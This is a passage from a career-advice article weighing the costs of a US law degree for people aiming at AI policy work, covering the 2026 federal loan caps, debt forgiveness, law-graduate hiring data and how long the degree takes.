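Better evidence comes from other fellowships. *How do public service fellowship programs impact fellows’ career trajectories*, a study by Harvard researchers for The People Lab, used data on more than 2,000 applicants to four American programmes to compare fellows with finalists who didn't take part. In the year after the fellowship, fellows were 30 percentage points more likely to hold a government job. The gap then shrank but lasted at least eight years from the start of the fellowship. Finalists had come through most of the same selection, so talent alone probably doesn't explain a gap this large. However, the study didn't cover Horizon, and one of the four programmes, the Presidential Management Fellowship, no longer exists.

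Law students and graduates in other fields compete for some of the same AI policy fellowships. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, lists a JD student at Howard University and a computer science graduate with a master's among its *2026 AI Policy Fellows*. GovAI had 74 people on its three-month fellowships in 2025, and alumni of its programmes went to Google DeepMind, the US Senate and the AI Security Institute that year, according to its *Annual Report 2025*.

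### Learning law without a JD

Many American law schools offer a master's for people who don't intend to practise law, often called a Master of Legal Studies or a Master of Studies in Law. It usually takes a year full time, accepts graduates in any subject and doesn't by itself qualify anyone for the bar exam. The degree is most useful to people who already have a profession and need to work with lawyers, such as an engineer moving into compliance. It is harder to recommend to someone starting out in policy, because a policy master's gives them more time for internships and may also let them take classes at the university's law school.

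People can also learn some of the law for free. Kevin Frazier, who co-wrote *Kicking the Tires*, has made an open course on AI safety and law. The course alone won't impress an employer much, but someone who uses it to write a sound analysis of a real bill will have work to show employers.

Compliance and privacy also have the newest figures on people's backgrounds. More than 1,600 people in over 60 countries answered a survey in March and April 2025 for the *Salary and Jobs Report 2025-26* from the IAPP, the professional association for privacy specialists. The report covers privacy and, for the first time, AI governance salaries. About 41% of respondents had law degrees, according to *IAPP Salary and Jobs Report 2025-26*, a summary by the software vendor Captain Compliance. Most respondents therefore work in these fields without one, although lawyers are much more common there than among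 congressional staff. The figure combines privacy with AI governance and includes countries where law is a first degree, so it is a poor guide to the value of an American JD.

### The pull towards commercial firms

Some people who go to law school to work on AI policy never return to the field. 80,000 Hours warns that students spend three years among classmates who want jobs at large corporate firms and often see those jobs as inevitable. In 2020 O'Keefe put starting pay at big firms at $190,000, which is hard to turn down with large loans to repay. Firms also recruit early, so a student who hasn't tried policy work by the second summer may have to choose between a firm and a field they know little about.

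80,000 Hours has only anecdotes that many people who plan on policy end up practising law instead. Employment figures are consistent with this but can't confirm it. Ten months after finishing, 76% of 2021 graduates of ABA-accredited schools had jobs that required passing a bar exam, as did 87% at Harvard and 96% at Columbia. These figures include government lawyers and public defenders, so they don't measure how strongly commercial firms attract graduates. They also don't separate students who changed their plans from those who had always wanted to practise. Separating them would require asking students about their plans when they arrive and following them after they leave.

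In the discussion with O'Keefe, one participant quoted the investor Peter Thiel, who quit a New York firm after seven months. Thiel said his colleagues found it hard to leave because so much of their identity came from having won a place there. O'Keefe agreed that some lawyers feel trapped and said that advice on unusual legal careers is hard to find. He recommended staying in close touch with people who share one's original aims, which for him meant effective altruists, planning one's career carefully, and watching for the temptation to continue just because of the time already spent.

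This advice is sensible, but O'Keefe got out partly through luck. O'Keefe also pointed out that most Harvard law graduates, including those at big firms, are satisfied with their careers, but a satisfying career in corporate law is still not work on AI policy.

### Jobs that stay closed

People who skip law school can't get some jobs later, however good they become at the work. They can't represent a government agency in court when a company challenges its rules, or become an AI company's general counsel. They can help a member of Congress decide what a bill should do, but the House's drafting office won't hire them to write the final text. Law schools also generally expect their professors to have a law degree, even those who never practise.

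Elsewhere the limit mostly affects people with only a bachelor's degree. 80,000 Hours thinks they may struggle to reach senior posts in agencies and think tanks, but a master's largely solves this. Congressional committees fall in between, because they employ many lawyers but also plenty of non-lawyers.

People disagree about how much the jobs closed to those without a law degree matter. In *AI safety policy needs to train legal practitioners*, an online discussion, one participant suggested that more practising lawyers could help write laws or work at the companies that matter. Another replied that lawyers inside the big AI companies have no more influence over them than the engineers do. Even if this is right, it doesn't apply to government lawyers, who can take a company to court.

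People who start without a law degree can still get one later. In the Harvard class that 80,000 Hours looked at, 63% of students had been out of college for at least two years. Part-time JDs typically take four years, and Georgetown and George Washington University, both in Washington, have well-regarded ones. A congressional aide who decides after two years to become a committee counsel can then apply to study full-time, or study in the evenings and keep their current job.

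## What each route costs in money and time

Most public advice on paying for law school predates a large change in federal student loans. Until July 2026, graduate students in the US could take out Grad PLUS loans for whatever their course cost, including rent and food. Congress closed that programme to new borrowers in the One Big Beautiful Bill Act of 2025 and capped their other federal loans. Applicants to expensive schools who don't win a large scholarship now have to find much of the money elsewhere.

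### Federal loans since July 2026

Federal student loan caps depend on the degree. Professional students, including JD students, can borrow $50,000 a year and $200,000 in total. Other graduate students can borrow $20,500 a year and $100,000 in total. The lower limits apply to an LLM degree, according to AccessLex's *One Big Beautiful Bill Act FAQs* (2025). They also apply to a policy master's, the main academic alternative to a JD. *Federal Student Loan Program Changes to Take Effect on July 1* (2026), a summary by the law firm Faegre Drinker, says this is because the Department of Education refused to treat public policy as a professional subject.

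A student can borrow up to $50,000 a year in federal loans, or $150,000 over a three-year JD, so the $200,000 total cap can limit only students with earlier graduate loans. Those loans count toward the total, so someone who borrowed $60,000 for a master's can borrow only $140,000 for a JD. Students who borrowed for their current program before July 2026 can keep using Grad PLUS for up to three years, and their advice about paying for law school may not apply to someone starting in 2027.

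Lawsuits have changed which degrees count as professional, but law's status hasn't changed. On June 24, 2026, a federal judge suspended part of the Education Department's definition, and the department temporarily added nursing, physical therapy and other subjects. The revised list still includes the JD but not the LLM, according to Federal Student Aid's *Update to List of Professional Degree Programs Due to Court Order* (2026). The two sides had agreed to file their final briefs by December 4, according to NASFAA's *Temporary Changes to Professional Student Loan Limits*. The outcome is unlikely to affect JD students, because the older regulation that Congress relied on already names law as a professional degree.

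In mid-June, a bill to classify more degrees as professional and a resolution to cancel the department's rule were pending in Congress. Cancelling the rule would not bring back Grad PLUS, because the caps are in the statute.

### A worked example

Highly ranked private law schools charged nearly $70,000 a year in tuition in 2021, according to 80,000 Hours. Assuming living costs of $30,000 a year, a student would need nearly $100,000 a year. Tuition has risen since 2021, so the bill in 2027 will probably be higher.

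Lost earnings in the table are based on $78,000 a year, which the Horizon and TechCongress fellowships pay people early in their careers. Many junior policy jobs pay less. For each $10,000 less in annual salary, the lost earnings for a three-year JD fall by $30,000, and summer jobs reduce them further.

| Route | Tuition and living costs | Most the student can borrow federally | Gap | Lost earnings |
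|---|---|---|---|---|
| JD at full price | $300,000 | $150,000 | $150,000 | $234,000 |
| JD with half tuition paid | $195,000 | $150,000 | $45,000 | $234,000 |
| JD with full tuition paid | $90,000 | $90,000 | None | $234,000 |
| One-year LLM at the same prices | $100,000 | $20,500 | $79,500 | $78,000 |
| SQE, for someone with a degree | £5,092 in exam fees, plus any course | Not applicable | Not applicable | None during paid qualifying work |

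Adding the second and last columns together overstates the cost of the degree, because the student would have to pay for food and rent in any case. Tuition plus lost earnings is a better measure, and it comes to $444,000 for the full-price JD and $148,000 for the LLM. The LLM figure excludes the cost of the earlier law degree that most LLM students already have.

Because SQE candidates can earn during their qualifying work, their main financial risk is failing an exam and having to pay for it again.

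Students have to fill the gap from savings, family, scholarships or private loans. Some private lenders set total limits between $100,000 and $250,000, according to Temple Law's *LL.M. & Graduate Law* (2026), so not all would lend the full $150,000. Trump administration officials wanted the caps to bring tuition down, according to ABC News' *Nursing gains 'professional' label for student loans after judge's ruling* (2026). Tuition cuts would narrow the gap, but applicants can't count on them. The caps don't rise with inflation, so the gap will widen if prices keep rising.

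Scholarships matter more to the choice of school than they did in 2020, when O'Keefe gave his advice on school rank and federal loans could cover the price of any of the top schools. Several top schools other than Harvard, Yale and Stanford offer large merit scholarships, often to applicants whose grades and test scores are well above the school's median. The University of Chicago gives several full- and half-tuition awards each year to attract students who would otherwise probably go to one of those three. For someone who plans to work on a government salary, Chicago on a full-tuition scholarship could easily be a better choice than Harvard at full price.

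Some state universities charged residents less than $20,000 a year in 2021. A student there who needed another $30,000 for living costs could borrow the whole amount in federal loans.

### Why debt forgiveness covers less

80,000 Hours says that applicants don't need their own money to attend law school and do useful work afterwards, especially if their school has a loan repayment assistance scheme, which helps graduates in lower-paid public-interest jobs repay their loans. At the more generous schools, graduates could keep around $40,000 a year after tax and loan payments, and the schemes often cancelled any remaining balance after ten years.

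Many graduates also counted on Public Service Loan Forgiveness, which cancels the remaining federal student debt after 120 monthly payments. Borrowers must work for a government or an eligible non-profit while making those payments, so a job at an AI company wouldn't qualify.

This advice was reasonable when the whole debt could be federal. But the federal programme doesn't cover private loans, as ABA Journal's *Federal Student Loan Update* points out, so it can no longer cancel debt above the cap.

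A single graduate of the full-price school might owe $150,000 in federal loans and $150,000 in private ones. *Strong Entry-Level Legal Employment Persists* (2026), a summary of graduate jobs data from the National Association for Law Placement, reports a median starting salary in government of $81,000 for the class of 2025. Under the Repayment Assistance Plan, the new income-based federal plan, the graduate would pay about 8% of that salary, or $540 a month. This wouldn't cover the interest at recent rates, but the government waives the unpaid interest and ensures that the principal falls by $50 a month. If the salary never rose, about $144,000 of the federal loans would remain after ten years, and the federal programme would cancel it.

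The private loan would cost far more to repay. At 8% interest over ten years, the payments would be about $1,820 a month, before counting interest that builds up during law school. They would take 27% of the pre-tax government salary, and payments on both loans would take 35%. At a firm with more than 500 lawyers, where the median starting salary is $225,000, the private loan payments would take less than 10%. The loan caps therefore give anyone who borrows to fill the gap a stronger reason to join a commercial firm.

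A good loan repayment scheme could still solve this problem if it covers private loans. Applicants should check this before relying on one, because schools have a reason to be less generous with private loans. In this example, a school could make the graduate's federal payments for ten years for about $65,000, and the government would cancel the rest. Repaying the private loan would cost the school nearly $220,000.

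Borrowers can also lose federal forgiveness by choosing the wrong repayment plan or by not choosing one. The department puts new borrowers who don't choose on the Tiered Standard plan, and payments under that plan don't count toward forgiveness.

Someone who starts law school in 2027 would not make the 120th payment until about the end of 2040, and the rules could change well before then. The Education Department recently tried to exclude employers it considered engaged in substantial illegal activity. Two court rulings on June 30, 2026 struck the rule down, and the department is appealing, according to The College Investor's *Education Department Moves To Revive Vacated PSLF Employer Rule At Appeals Courts* (2026).

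### The job market for law graduates

Ten months after graduation, 92.8% of the law school class of 2025 were employed, just below the previous year's record. A record 84.6% had jobs that required, or were expected to require, bar admission.

The rates held up largely because the class was smaller. The numbers of jobs and graduates both fell by about 2,700. Most of these students started in 2022, before the recent surge in applications. *Law school admissions expert sees ‘dangerous one-two punch’* (Angelo, 2026) reports that the number of applicants rose by more than 40% in two years. More applicants make admission and merit scholarships harder to win. They don't necessarily mean more graduates, because schools have limited places, but any school that expands will send more graduates into the market around 2028 to 2030.

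Hiring fell most in jobs that matter for AI governance. The federal government hired about 690 members of the class of 2025, excluding judicial clerks, 37% fewer than the year before. *Employment for the Class of 2025* (Gray and Taylor, 2026) attributes this drop to the hiring freeze of January 2025, when agencies withdrew offers that students had already accepted. Public-interest hiring fell by 14%. Hiring in Washington, DC, fell by 13.2%, compared with 7.7% nationally.

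A freeze could end quickly, so these figures are weak evidence about federal hiring in 2030. But they show that a student can lose a government job months before graduating through no fault of their own. Most of the affected students seem to have found other work, which supports O'Keefe's argument that a JD leaves people with many options. However, people set on AI policy may not be satisfied with another legal job.

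Few people go straight from law school into policy jobs that don't need a licence. The closest category in the statistics is "JD Advantage", meaning jobs where the degree helps but bar admission isn't required. NALP's *Class 2025 National Summary Report* counts 304 such jobs in government and 169 in public-interest organisations, across every field of law and policy. Together they make up less than 1.5% of the jobs the class found. The small number doesn't prove that these jobs are hard to get, because many graduates prefer to practise and some will move into policy later.

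The government jobs in this category paid a median of $80,000, almost the same as government jobs that required a licence. A new graduate who goes into government therefore gets little extra pay for being a lawyer.

### Whether AI is reducing junior legal hiring

Law firms with more than 500 lawyers hired about 540 fewer graduates from the class of 2025, the first fall since the class of 2014. Gray, who runs NALP, asks whether this is a correction after several unusually strong years or a lasting change caused partly by generative AI. She notes that hiring by businesses other than law firms has also fallen, to its lowest level in 35 years, which may point to a broader change.

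AI is probably not the main cause of the fall in hiring at large firms, given the timing. These firms mostly hire from their summer recruits, whom they usually choose about two years before graduation. They would have chosen most of the class of 2025 in 2023, when few firms had much experience with the new tools. Law-firm hiring also fell sharply in 2010, after the financial crisis, and again in 2015. Firms with 101 to 250 lawyers hired slightly more graduates in 2025, their highest total since 2008.

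Because of the same delay, the latest employment figures can't show how firms are responding to the AI models of 2026. Summer programmes give earlier evidence, and the number of students in them has fallen sharply over the past two years. Gray expects this to reduce hiring from the class of 2026, but firms may have cut the programmes for reasons other than AI.

Mike Spivey, an admissions consultant, told Angelo in January 2026 that AI had not yet affected hiring, because law firms are cautious and pull back whenever an AI failure makes the news. His observation was informed, but he had not measured the effect, and AI models have improved since.

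Forecasts are gloomier than the data. Spivey expects firms to use AI more over time, and worries that a hiring slowdown could coincide with record numbers of students. Jen Leonard, who advises leaders in the legal profession, thinks firms could cut junior jobs in a recession, as they have before, but then use AI for some of the work instead of hiring again when the economy recovers. Neither forecast is specific enough for a 2027 entrant to estimate how many jobs there will be in 2030, but both make it look riskier to borrow heavily while counting on a $225,000 job as a fallback.

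### Whether three years is too long

Someone who starts a JD in autumn 2027 will graduate in spring 2030, take the bar exam that summer and probably get a licence late that year. If governments and AI companies make their most important decisions about AI before then, the student will have missed the chance to influence those decisions as a lawyer.

Whether law school is worth the time depends heavily on how long a person's policy work is expected to make a difference. This rough estimate leaves out financial costs and assumes that a year of policy work is worth the same whenever they do it, and that they do none during the three years of law school. If their work can make a difference only until 2035, they have eight years without the degree or five with it, so the degree would have to make each remaining year at least 60% more valuable. If they have 30 useful years after graduation, a 10%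 improvement is enough.

People disagree widely about how fast AI will advance, but faster progress wouldn't necessarily end the legal work sooner. If Congress passes a major AI law in 2028, agencies may spend years writing rules under it, and companies may then challenge those rules in court. Government lawyers who qualify in 2030 could be defending the rules for much of that decade. But someone who wants to help draft the law itself should probably not be in law school in 2028.

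A licence also gives some protection from automation, because a company can't send an AI system to argue its case in court. But this protects the lawyer who signs the documents and appears before the judge much more than the junior lawyers who prepare the case. If one licensed lawyer can supervise AI doing the work of several juniors, the firm can follow the rules and still hire fewer graduates.

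The calculation above also assumes that students do nothing useful for three years, which is too pessimistic. According to 80,000 Hours, many students spend only 30 to 40 hours a week on coursework in the second and third years. They can also do policy work in summers and clinics. If a student does the equivalent of one full year of policy work during the degree, the required improvement in the 2035 case falls from 60% to 40%. Less time on coursework may mean lower grades, which matter for selective government legal jobs but less for policy jobs that don't require a lawyer.

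Part-time study reduces the delay in a different way, by letting the student keep working in AI policy throughout. A four-year evening JD that starts in 2027 ends in 2031, and at $78,000 a year the student would earn $312,000 before tax in that time. The new loan rules make this harder to finance in any one year, because the government now reduces loans in proportion to the student's course load. At Florida International University, a student taking nine credits instead of twelve gets 75% of the full loan, and one taking fewer than six gets nothing, according to FIU Law's *Federal Financial Aid Changes*. Four years at 75% still allow $150,000 in federal loans, the same as three years full time. The workload is a harder problem than the financing, because three-quarters of a 50-hour first-year week is nearly 38 hours of study on top of a job.
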